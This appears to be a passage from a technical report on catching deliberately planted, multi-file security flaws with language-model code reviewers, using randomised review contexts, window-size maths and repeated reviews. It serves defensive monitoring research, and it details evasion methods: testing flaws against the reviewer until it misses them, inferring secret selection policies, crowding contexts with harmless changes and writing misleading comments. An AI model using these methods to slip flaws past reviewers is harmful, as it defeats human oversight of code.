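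The rule of choosing equally or not at all depends on the model, as the example with harms of 10 and 5 shows. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which the defender can choose any classifier and different attacks earn different rewards. The defender has to randomise, but only over a few rules that set a threshold on the attacker's reward, and with unequal probabilities. Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, also find that random thresholds help the defender, since they force a rational attacker into less efficient attacks.

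*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) explains how randomizing the classifier makes evasion harder. An attacker who does not know the exact classifier has to modify a message or file more heavily to evade detection as often. Someone writing a cross-unit flaw can respond to random sampling similarly, by splitting the flaw among more units, which makes it harder to build and maintain.

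Some theoretical claims for randomization are very broad. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture performs better in the worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one designed to counter the best attack on the first. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives more specific sufficient conditions. Randomization helps if the best fixed classifier makes some errors under attack and attackers' best responses to another, equally good classifier are entirely different. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* similarly requires that no single input defeats every option.

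This last condition rules out some policies that look random. Suppose a system has two fixed ways to divide the codebase into 19 groups and picks one by coin toss before each sweep. Each division covers 5% of pairs, so together they cover at most 10%. An author who knows both divisions can choose a pair from the remaining 90% or more, so the guarantee is still zero.

Randomising over 20 groupings can be enough if the developers choose them well. If a system picks one of the affine plane's 20 passes at random, every pair has a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a context, even if all 20 passes are public. This is the highest chance that 19 contexts can guarantee for every pair.

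### Should the policy stay secret?

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who advises designers to assume that opponents know the system in detail but sees nothing wrong with then trying to keep it secret. His example of secrecy hindering an opponent is the German Enigma cipher machine, which British codebreakers found harder to attack because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. An author who has to guess the selection policy might likewise waste effort or choose a combination that the system covers well.

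How much secrecy adds depends on how unevenly the policy treats different combinations. It adds nothing to uniform sampling. A fixed grouping depends on it entirely, with a 5% chance of detecting a randomly placed flaw while the grouping is secret and no chance against an author who knows it. A policy that makes half its draws uniformly and uses the other half for related files falls in between. An author who knows this policy can choose a pair of files with a 1 in 760 chance of appearing together, while one who chooses blindly faces a 1 in 380 chance on average. Secrecy would therefore double the chance of detection, unless the author guessed that unrelated files appear together less often.

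One argument against relying on secrecy is that a selection policy is hard to replace. A leaked policy can compromise every review until the developers notice and change it, whereas a leaked random draw compromises only one. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for weaknesses in the policy.

Authors can also reconstruct a policy from its results. Vorobeychik and Li prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. When the defender switches randomly between classifiers, the copy is less accurate, and the remaining error depends on how often the classifiers disagree. The theorem doesn't cover selection policies directly, but review comments give an author similar evidence.

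An author may also be able to calculate the best reply. In the sensor game of Lin and colleagues, an attacker who can see the sensors can find the best route with a standard shortest-path algorithm. If the attacker knows only the probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always solves it. Their best shortcut still found the best attack in 992 of 1,000 small test cases.

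Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that a defender who commits to a strategy the attacker can observe sometimes does better, and never does worse, than if both sides chose at once. In one of his examples, the defender's payoff is 2 if the attacker can observe none of the strategy, 3.5 if part of it and 6.5 if all of it.

In code review, the benefit could come from deterrence. With a recognition rate of 60%, an anchored draw catches a given pair 3% of the time. An author who weighs gains against losses would hold back only if the loss from getting caught were more than about 32 times the gain from success. This is a high threshold for a single review, but an author who doesn't believe the reviews happen has no reason to hold back at all.

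Authors usually see only the reviews that produce comments, so developers could save money by quietly skipping some of the random reviews. Conitzer points out that a defender can't build a reputation for actions nobody can observe. Developers who want their policy to be a deterrent would need to give some proof that they follow it.

Shannon assumed that an enemy knows the system. If the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, he argued, the choice of cipher is part of the key, with its own probabilities. Similarly, a secret selection policy protects the code only to the extent that the author can't predict it, and developers will rarely be able to quantify how predictable it is. It is safer to calculate the guarantee as if the policy were public and treat any protection from secrecy as extra.

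### Flaws that the reviewer misses in every context

Random selection changes which units the reviewer sees together, but it can't help with a flaw the reviewer misses even when it sees all the units. If *q* is zero, the chance of detection is zero regardless of the co-occurrence probability. Vorobeychik and Li describe the same limit for classifiers. An attacker who finds an input that every classifier gets wrong will always succeed, however the defender randomizes among them.

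An author with access to the reviewer model can search for such a flaw in advance. They place all the flaw's units in a context with randomly chosen companions, run the reviewer, and rewrite the code until the reviewer stops reporting the flaw. If the finished version passes 100 fresh trials, the author can be about 95% confident that *q* is below 3%. The input for those trials costs about $46, at 57,000 tokens per trial and $8 per million input tokens. The system's random choice of companions gives little protection, because the author can sample from the same policy.

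Partial blind spots also lower the guarantee. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of flaws in half of the pairs and 10% in the other half, and the author knows which pairs are which. Uniform sampling then guarantees only a tenth of 1 in 380, or 1 in 3,800.

The system could sample the difficult pairs more often, but the averaging argument limits the improvement. To catch a flaw in every pair with probability at least *v*, the system must bring each pair together with probability at least *v*/*q*, using that pair's own recognition rate. For one context of 19 units, these probabilities can add up to no more than 171, so

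*v* ≤ 171 / (the sum of 1/*q* over all pairs)

In this example the limit is about 1 in 2,111, less than twice what uniform sampling provides. A single pair with a recognition rate of zero makes the sum infinite and the guarantee zero. No selection policy can fix that, so the developers would have to change the reviewer, for instance by using a different model or giving it different instructions.

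## Does the reviewer notice a flaw once all its parts are in view?

The best current models recognise about three-quarters of the security flaws in real code changes when they can read both the change and the code around it. The rate is lower for weaker models, for flaws that involve many files and for contexts with a lot of unrelated material. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had each introduced a real vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models received the change, its commit message and the repository, with no hint of what was wrong. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and the results for GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were not significantly different. MiniMax M3 found 32.5%.

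These scores are close to the recognition rate, *q*, but the models had to open any files outside the change themselves. The model opened none of the files that held the flaw in only 1.5% of misses, mainly because the change nearly always included one of them. In the other misses, the model may still have left other relevant files unread.

Newer models find more vulnerabilities. With the same software and reasoning setting, GPT-6 sol found 76.2% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found 55.8%. The newer model found 58 that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one found.

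Across the eight models, the average rate was 69.6% when a single file explained the flaw and 38.5% when the explanation took five or more. Change size doesn't fully explain the drop, since the rate also fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched at least six files. The count of explaining files isn't the same as *k*, because it includes supporting files that a reviewer may not need. Flaws spread over many files may also be harder in other ways. But if the pattern holds for planted flaws, an author who splits a flaw further lowers both the co-occurrence probability and *q*.

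### What counts as noticing?

A reviewer can object to a dangerous change for the wrong reason. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues examined, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported a memory leak and three others described a logic bug. A test that checked only the location of each comment would have counted all seven as successes.

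In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how often reviewers block a vulnerable change with how often they correctly explain why. They ran their own reviewer, PRGuard, and the commercial CodeRabbit on 12 changes with confirmed vulnerabilities. Each blocked ten, but PRGuard correctly explained and supported its objection in ten cases and CodeRabbit in four. The sample favors PRGuard, which had discovered these vulnerabilities, so the six changes that CodeRabbit blocked without a correct, supported explanation are the more informative result.

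The difference matters when the author is untrusted. If the reviewer blocks a change over a minor issue, the author can fix that issue and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in place. A wrong explanation would still help if it led a person to investigate the code thoroughly. A test that counts every rejection as a success tends to overstate *q*.

Missing checks seem especially hard for reviewers to explain. Of 14 changes that lacked a necessary check, both reviewers blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the actual flaws as the other reviewer. The theatre's booking program has such a flaw, with a misleading comment in each file. Chen and colleagues therefore require a reviewer to treat comments, documentation and tests in a change as untrusted and to confirm their claims in the code.

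Switching to another reviewer model also has limits as a remedy for flaws that one model always misses. Yang and colleagues found 23 vulnerabilities that all eight models missed, when fewer than one would be expected if the models' errors were independent. At least four models commented on nearly all of the code changes containing these vulnerabilities, so the shared failure was mostly in diagnosing the flaw. Some of the 23 may have been counted as missed because the reference answer was too hard to match.

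### Flaws split into three parts

The vulnerabilities above were accidental. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested reviewers on 199 flaws, each deliberately divided among three routine-looking work requests. A flaw became exploitable only after all three requests were complete, and an automatic attack on the running program confirmed that each one was exploitable. The reviewer then read the three changes together as one diff, so every changed part was in view.

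Ten reviewers given ordinary instructions and only the diff approved 25% of the flawed changes on average. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest, at 9.5%, and Grok 4.20 Reasoning the most, at 38.2%. If every rejection counts as recognition, *q* was between 62% and 90% for these flaws.

Access to the whole repository lowered the average miss rate to about 16%. The rate fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and GPT reviewers and by 14 for Kimi K2.6, but by only two for GLM-5 and not at all for Gemini 3 Flash. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model tested separately, the miss rate was 11 points higher with the repository than without it. Steinberg and Gal attribute this increase to the extra code diluting the model's attention to the change.

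They also tried telling the reviewer to act as a penetration tester, a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The reviewer had to name a specific category of weakness to reject a change.

| Reviewer | Missed with the diff only | Missed with the repository | Missed with the diff and a penetration tester's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
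| GPT-5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

The new instructions helped all five reviewers, and helped all but GPT-5.4 more than repository access did. They are an attractive way to raise *q* because they don't enlarge the context. But Steinberg and Gal had selected the flaws partly by testing them on reviewers with ordinary instructions, which may exaggerate the improvement. A reviewer that rejects more of everything will also miss fewer flaws. With the new instructions, Gemma rejected 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. An author who knew about the instructions could also write flaws designed to get past them, which this test did not allow.

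Security tools do not always help models recognize vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate was 8.3 percentage points lower in OpenAI's Codex Security tool than in the ordinary coding tool, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost.

### Harmless changes in the same context

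In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) report the test most relevant to window size. They built 208 attacks on ten real projects, almost all written in Python, and split each attack across two to eight pull requests (median three). They confirmed that removing any part disabled the attack and that the software kept working at every stage.

Splitting an attack across several pull requests did not make it harder to detect. Six combinations of review tool and model detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks when each arrived in one pull request. When the parts arrived separately, the rates were the same or up to five percentage points higher. The reviewer could still read the earlier parts in the repository, and it had several chances to notice the attack.

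Crowding the context had a much larger effect. The researchers added up to 24 real, harmless pull requests from the same project. The reviewer either read everything at once or read the pull requests one at a time, with the rest of the repository available. All these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in three tools.

| Review tool | Attack alone in the context | Attack and 24 harmless changes in one context | Same changes, reviewed one at a time |
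|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 56% | 16% | 50% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 22% | 60% |
| Copilot Code Review | 61% | 22% | 54% |

The researchers ran each attack once per condition and tool. With 208 attacks, chance could easily produce a difference of a few percentage points between two conditions, but not a fall of about 40 points. A separate model judged whether each report had identified the attack, so the rates depend on that model's accuracy.

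With 24 harmless changes, most of the advantage of reviewing changes one at a time must come from avoiding a crowded context. Separate reviews also give the reviewer more attempts, but when there were no harmless changes, they raised detection by only one to four points over a single review of the whole attack. Wang and colleagues do not identify why a crowded context lowers detection. The reviewer may overlook relevant lines in a long input, or it may spread a limited number of comments over too many changes.

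The size of the effect in stronger models is uncertain. The most capable model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed changes only one at a time. Its detection rate fell from 79% to 66% when 16 harmless pull requests separated the parts of an attack. None of the other five combinations had a larger drop, so greater ability did not protect it in that test. In tests by Yang and colleagues, which included newer models, all eight models found fewer vulnerabilities in changes that touched more than five files, although the difference was not statistically clear for GPT-5.6 sol. Those changes also came from different projects and contained different flaws, so this comparison is a much weaker test than adding harmless code to a fixed attack.

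An author can also make a flaw harder to recognize by how they describe the code. When Wang and colleagues mixed each part of an attack with genuine code under a description that plausibly covered both, detection was 10 to 18 points lower than for the parts alone. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) makes the general point that a model's verdict depends on both the code and the surrounding text, including commit messages, the author's identity and earlier verdicts. A system that reviews randomly selected units can leave out the author's description, which removes one of these influences.

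### Does related code help or distract?

The harmless pull requests were unrelated to the attacks. Results are mixed on whether code connected to a flaw helps instead.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early test of whether OpenAI's o3 could find a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Given about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, which included the code for every other command the server handles, it found the flaw in 1 of 100. With the larger context, o3 also found a similar flaw elsewhere in the server that Heelan had not known about. Today's models are far stronger than o3, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

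In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a function was vulnerable, with and without the code of the functions it calls or the functions that call it. The extra code made no statistically significant difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 74% to 54% when it was also given the called functions, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 88% to 77% when it was given the callers.

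This test is weak evidence against supplying related code, for two reasons. First, every function in it was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%, and a drop in score could mean only that a model had become less likely to give that answer. Second, when shown only the vulnerable function, the models explained the flaw correctly in 94% of the cases that Lira and colleagues checked by hand, so most of these flaws could be recognized without a second function and were not cross-unit flaws in the strict sense. The kernel flaw that Qwen3-4B identified only after seeing two helper functions is a better example of related code providing essential information.

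*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 250 malicious projects, where the harmful code is usually more blatant than a subtle flaw. The model missed 4.1% when it read whole repositories, 3.4% when it read only the files that contained sensitive operations, and 0.5% when it read short extracts. Another quarter of the repositories were too long for it to read whole. The researchers prepared the extracts by hand, knowing where the malicious code was, which no reviewer could do in practice. Nearly all the difference between whole repositories and extracts came from JavaScript, where the miss rate fell from 16.3% to 2.0%. In the other four languages, the model missed very little in any of the three forms.

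Their automatic version, which is more realistic, starts from sensitive operations, such as running a command or sending data, and follows the chain of calls outward. On 500 samples, it detected 89% of the malicious code when it followed one level of calls, 93% at three levels and 90% at five. The extra levels first supplied code the model needed, then mostly added length. Replacing the extracts with whole files lowered detection by two to six percentage points, depending on the language.

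These results suggest that the useful size of the context depends on whether the next piece of code contains something the reviewer lacks. Uniform random sampling selects units without regard to whether the reviewer needs them, so it includes many irrelevant units for a chance of including the relevant one.

### Code in the prompt and code within reach

A system can put code directly into the reviewer's prompt or let the reviewer open it when needed. The second method avoids much of the dilution, because an unopened file takes up no room in the context. In MOSAIC-Bench, reviewers could search the repository, and most benefited. In PRWeaver, disabling the commands that let the reviewer inspect the project's history lowered detection by 4 to 11 points, but putting many past changes into one prompt lowered it far more.

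Lookup tools help only if the model uses them well. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had four models search a production codebase of about 150 source files for vulnerabilities that were not yet public. Some runs received a call graph in the prompt, with notes on where outside data enters the program. Others received a shorter graph and a tool for querying the rest, and a third group received general material such as documentation and configuration files. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

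| Model | No added context | Call graph in the prompt | Call graph to query | General material in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 17.5 |

All four models found more flaws with the graph in the prompt than with the query tool. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files, while Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. Too little tool use is therefore a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's gap than for Gemma's, though with two runs GPT-5.5's gap could partly be chance.

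The large drops for Composer and GLM-5.1 need caution because something besides the context probably differed. Their runs without added context cost about three and five times as much as those with the call graph. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise another comparison, which changed both the instructions and the context. Fuller instructions and a call graph made with a different program, CodeQL, together nearly doubled Gemma's findings but left GPT-5.5's unchanged. When the instructions were the same, the CodeQL graph improved only Gemma's total.

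A defence based on random sampling needs to put the sampled units in the prompt, where the reviewer will read them. A reviewer that instead looks code up by following leads may never open a file that the author has kept free of leads. A system can still let the reviewer open other files to check what the sampled units depend on.

### What would differ in a random context?

None of these studies tested whether a reviewer recognizes a flaw among randomly chosen distant files. The harmless pull requests in PRWeaver are the closest equivalent, but the reviewer there saw only recent changes and was asked to judge them. In an anchored review, only one unit is new and the others may be years old. In a uniform draw, nothing indicates where to look. Either difference could lower *q*, because the reviewer has to consider how every unit might interact with every other.

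Random contexts also leave out much of the code each unit depends on. Heelan included the code that sets up and closes connections because o3 would otherwise have had to guess how the data structures worked, which Heelan expected to cause more false alarms. A context of 19 files from different parts of a program would leave many such gaps. But code with little in common may be easier to keep apart than 24 changes to the same project. The existing evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

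Average rates also poorly predict how well the reviewer will do against an author who tests flaws in advance and keeps those it misses. A useful experiment would hide the same set of known cross-unit flaws among random companions, vary the number of companions and include clean contexts for comparison. This would measure *q* as a function of the window size, *q*(*m*), which a system needs in order to choose its window.

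### How large should the window be?

A larger window brings more units together but may make the reviewer less likely to notice a flaw among them. The best window size depends on whether the review is anchored. Suppose a system can read *B* units in total, counting repeats. With a window of *m* units, it can run *B*/*m* reviews.

Without anchoring, each review contains a given pair with probability of about (*m*/*n*)². As long as the reviews cover only a small share of all pairs, the chance of detecting a flaw in that pair is about

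(*B*/*m*) × (*m*/*n*)² × *q*(*m*) = *B* × *m* × *q*(*m*) / *n*²

Because the budget and codebase size are fixed, the window should grow only while *m* × *q*(*m*) rises. Doubling it is worthwhile if the recognition rate falls by less than half.

In an anchored review, one half of the pair is always present and the other appears with probability of about *m*/*n*. The chance of detection is then about

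(*B*/*m*) × (*m*/*n*) × *q*(*m*) = *B* × *q*(*m*) / *n*

Window size matters only through its effect on recognition, because reading the same number of companions covers about the same number of pairs whether they are split into many small groups or a few large ones. Anchored windows should therefore be as small as recognition allows.

These approximations are less accurate for very small windows. In the unanchored formula, *m* should strictly be *m* − 1. The anchored formula needs an extra factor of (*m* − 1)/*m*, because every review uses one place to reread the changed unit, which is half the reading in a window of two units.

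In the codebase of 361 units, a budget of 95 units would allow one anchored review of 95 units, five reviews of 19 units each, or 19 reviews of five units each. If the system never repeats a companion, these options cover 26%, 25% and 21% of the pairs that include the changed unit. The five-unit windows are therefore better than the 19-unit windows if they raise the recognition rate by a relative increase of more than about 18%, such as from 60% to 72%.

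Results for crowded contexts suggest that a larger window helps unanchored review but hurts anchored review. In PRWeaver, adding 24 harmless changes to a typical three-change attack cut recognition to about a third of its starting value. If changes behaved like units and the flaw were a pair, the 27-change window would still catch about four times as many flaws as the 3-change window for the same amount of reading in unanchored review, because it contains so many more pairs. In anchored review, it would catch only about half as many.

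Heelan's results would favour the smaller window even without anchoring, because the detection rate fell eightfold while the input grew only 3.7-fold, from about 27,000 to 100,000 tokens. But the two sizes would have been equally good if the 100 runs with the larger input had produced about two successes instead of one, so the test can't establish which size was better for o3.

If, hypothetically, each extra unit in the context reduced *q* by 5% of its current value, the best window for catching pairs would be 20 or 21 units without anchoring and five units with it.

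Larger windows work better for flaws that need more units. For a flaw that needs *k* units, the chance of detection is about *B* × *m*^(*k* − 1) × *q*(*m*) / *n*^*k* without anchoring and *B* × *m*^(*k* − 2) × *q*(*m*) / *n*^(*k* − 1) with it. With the same invented curve, the best window for triples is 40 or 41 units without anchoring and 22 with it. If the number of parts an author will use isn't known in advance, the window size has to be a compromise. In this example, an anchored window of 12 units achieves about 80% of the best possible detection rate for both pairs and triples.

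## How much do repeated reviews add?

A language model that misses a flaw in code may catch it on a second review, because its output is partly random and two reviews of the same code can reach different verdicts. How much a repeated review adds depends on why the model missed the flaw the first time.

### Three ways to repeat a review

Repeating a review with the same reviewer and context removes misses due to chance, where the reviewer can recognise the flaw but happened to look elsewhere. It does not help when the reviewer never recognises the flaw in that context, or when the context lacks some of the flaw's units.

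A system can also reorder the units or change which other units appear with them, which may prevent misses caused by position or distraction. For example, *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models can miss vulnerabilities near the end of a file, so a reviewer might notice one of these if it came first. A new random draw can also bring together units that were not in the same context before, which neither reordering nor plain repetition can do.

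Finally, a system can use a different reviewer model. This helps with flaws that the first model never recognises, unless the second model misses them too. It can't help if the relevant code units are not in the same context.

The system should start each review in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models that reviewed their work a second time in the same session did worse than models that reviewed it in a new one. The data did not establish that a review in a fresh session works better than a single review in the original session.

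### Why the simple formula is too optimistic

Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching any given flaw when all the flaw's units are in view, and reviews are independent. Ten such reviews all miss a flaw with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so together they catch about 97% of flaws.

Some real flaws are easier to catch than others. In the extreme case, a reviewer always catches 30% of flaws and never catches the rest. Its average catch rate is still 30%, but ten reviews catch no more flaws than one review.

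The beta distribution describes cases in between. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If catch rates follow a Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution, the mean is again 30%, but about 31% of flaws have a catch rate below 10%, and 6% have one above 80%.

The density of this distribution at a catch rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). A flaw with catch rate *p* survives *i* reviews with probability (1 − *p*)^*i*. Multiplying the two gives the distribution of catch rates among the surviving flaws, which is another beta distribution with *b* + *i* in place of *b*. The next review therefore catches a surviving flaw with probability

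*a* / (*a* + *b* + *i*) = 0.6 / (2 + *i*)

The first review catches 30% of flaws, the second catches 20% of those left, the third 15% and the tenth only 5.5%, because the easy flaws go first. The share that survives all ten reviews is

(1.4/2) × (2.4/3) × (3.4/4) × … × (10.4/11) ≈ 0.264

so ten reviews catch about 74%.

| Reviews | Flaws caught if all have a 30% catch rate | Flaws caught if rates follow Beta(0.6, 1.4) |
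|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 44% |
| 3 | 66% | 52% |
| 5 | 83% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 74% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 82% |

With the varied rates, it would take about 465 reviews to catch 97%.

Any variation in catch rates has this effect. For two reviews, the increase in the share of missed flaws equals the variance of the catch rates, which is 0.07 here (0.7² + 0.07 = 0.56). Variation also increases the share missed when there are more than two reviews, because (1 − *p*)^*R* is a convex function of *p*, so its average over varied rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

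*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for tests of language models, between noise from a model giving different answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. In the beta example, the outcome of a single review of a randomly chosen flaw has a variance of 0.21. Differences between flaws account for 0.07 of this. The other 0.14 comes from chance variation between reviews of the same flaw, and is the only part that repeated reviews can average out.

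The gap widens if an author tests flaws before submitting them. Suppose the author writes flaws with these varied catch rates and submits one that ten trial reviews missed. One more review of the same kind would have an expected 0.6/12, or 5%, chance of catching it, and ten more would catch it only 32% of the time.

### What repeated runs find in practice

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran the same scan ten times on Pillow, a Python image library. Their scanner turns past vulnerabilities into rules, finds code that matches a rule and asks a model whether each match is a real bug. In every run, GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 places in the code, in the same batches.

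Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, and the ten runs together produced 243 different ones. The average run contained 55.3% of them. The table compares the results with what would happen if every finding had a 55.3% chance of appearing in each run.

| | If all findings were equally likely | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 243 found by three runs | 91% | 75.8% |
| Share of the 243 found by five runs | 98% | 85.7% |
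| Findings in all ten runs | fewer than 1 | 56 |
| Findings in only one run | about 1 | 55 |

Some findings were much more likely to appear than others, and ten runs probably did not produce all of them. Chao2, a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, gives an estimate of about 302 findings that the scanner could report in total. Nobody confirmed the findings by running the code, so some of the rare ones may be false alarms.

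When the model's verdict on one disputed place changed between runs, its verdicts on other disputed places in the same batch also tended to change, with a correlation of 0.71. Changes in different batches were unrelated. If code reviewers behave similarly, a single review may by chance miss several flaws in its context.

Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version that Wu and colleagues scanned. Only five were in places the model was shown. A typical run reported one of the five, and ten runs together reported four. The scanner's earlier steps had left out the other 16, so more runs could not have found them. Extra runs also cannot find a cross-unit flaw if its units never share a context.

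Repeated reviews add least for flaws that a model detects easily. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. The reference was a set of 44 findings from a security scanner sold by their employer, Snyk, so the study measures agreement with that scanner rather than accuracy. Counting each configuration separately, the models matched 158 reference findings at least once and 134 of them in all five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 findings every time, so its last four runs added no new matches.

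Claude's other reports were much less stable. Of 161 that matched nothing in the reference set, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. A stable report could still be wrong. All 25 runs on one project reported that an attacker could inject commands into a database query, but the function they flagged only printed the query and was not connected to a database.

Models can miss a flaw just as consistently. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. They used five prompts and ran every combination three times. All 90 attempts on one plugin missed its vulnerability, including 36 in which the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

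An average score can hide much of this variation. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in 35% of attempts in each of the three rounds, but its result changed between rounds for half of the combinations of plugin and prompt.

For ordinary code review, *SWR-Bench* tested a method that reviews a pull request several times and uses another model call to merge the reports. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of known problems found from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, the share of comments that were correct, stayed at about 17%. If each review had independently had a 13.9% chance of finding each problem, ten reviews would have found 78% of them. Part of the shortfall may come from the merging step, which is meant to remove comments that appear in only a few reviews.

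### Another run or another model?

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Cadek and Buran, 2026) suggests that mixing models can be far cheaper than running the best one repeatedly. The study ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 published vulnerabilities. The strongest model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 per run. Reaching an 80% chance of finding at least 45 cost $41 with repeated scans by the strongest model, and under $1 with a mix of cheap models.

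The researchers deliberately picked vulnerabilities that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. Extra runs help most with such flaws, and the choice excludes those that every model always misses. The costs therefore give little indication of how well repeated runs or a mix of models would work on an ordinary set of flaws, let alone on flaws that an author designed to escape notice.

The paper also reports substantial overdispersion, meaning that results vary more than independent runs with a fixed catch rate would allow, and gives a figure of κ ≈ 6.8. A higher κ actually means less overdispersion. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, call κ a concentration parameter, and Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, give the formula. If a statistical model predicts that a reviewer will catch a certain flaw at rate *p*, the actual catch rate follows a Beta(κ*p*,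 κ(1 − *p*)) distribution. (They also write that a smaller κ means repeated runs agree less than independent ones would, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

In these terms, the Beta(0.6, 1.4) example has a κ of 2. The correlation between two runs is 1/(κ + 1), so it is one third in the example and about 13% if κ is 6.8. At a predicted rate of 30%, ten runs catch about 89% of flaws if κ is 6.8, compared with 74% in the example and 97% under the simple formula. This calculation covers only the variation that the predicted rates leave unexplained. Differences in the predicted rates themselves would further reduce the gain from repetition.

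HoF-Bench gives a less selective comparison, although its 95 vulnerabilities also come from a single company, AISLE, which sells AI security analysis and found them with its own system. Ten inexpensive models each scanned the relevant files four times. Four runs found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run of the same model. Four runs of the best model found 65, while one run from each of the four leading models found an average of 68. Mixing models therefore helped only slightly for the same number of runs, but the advantage was larger relative to cost. Twelve runs across three cheap models found 70 for $66, while the best model's four runs cost $128.

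All ten models missed the same 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities in all four runs. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.03. Yang and colleagues found a similar excess of shared misses among eight stronger models. Paina and colleagues add that models from different companies tend to report similar types of bug, which differ from the types a project's maintainers fix.

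In the Pillow experiment, changing the model made little difference. One run of GPT-5 mini contained 78% of the findings from a run of the much more expensive GPT-5.5, about the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini covered 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models each reported. Every model received a rule specifying exactly what to look for, which probably left them less room to differ than an open-ended review would. All four models also came from OpenAI.

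### Does changing the company help?

No published experiment appears to have compared repeated reviews in varied contexts with the same number of reviews in one fixed context, though several have made similar comparisons.

In half of their runs, Simecek and colleagues gave the reviewer a short briefing on the surrounding code, written by another model call. The 40 runs per vulnerability with a briefing found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and the 40 without one added only one more. This suggests that varying the prompt found little that plain repetition had not already found. But every prompt included the files with the flaw, so the test could not show the benefit of bringing separated units together. The researchers have published the individual runs, so two runs with a briefing and two without could be compared with four of the same kind.

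Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, merged comments from a review given only the code change with comments from one also given related code. At least one comment led to the same correction that the human developers had made in 21.8% of cases without the related code, 25.6% with it and 28.0% with the merged list. The comparison did not include two reviews with the same context, so the gain from merging could come from the different context or simply from having a second review.

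At launch, Cursor's commercial code reviewer, Bugbot, ran eight reviews in parallel and shuffled the order of the changes in each, according to *Bug bot efficiency*, a thread on Cursor's forum that quotes the company's blog. *Building a better Bugbot* calls shuffling combined with voting "surprisingly effective", but doesn't compare it with unshuffled reviews.

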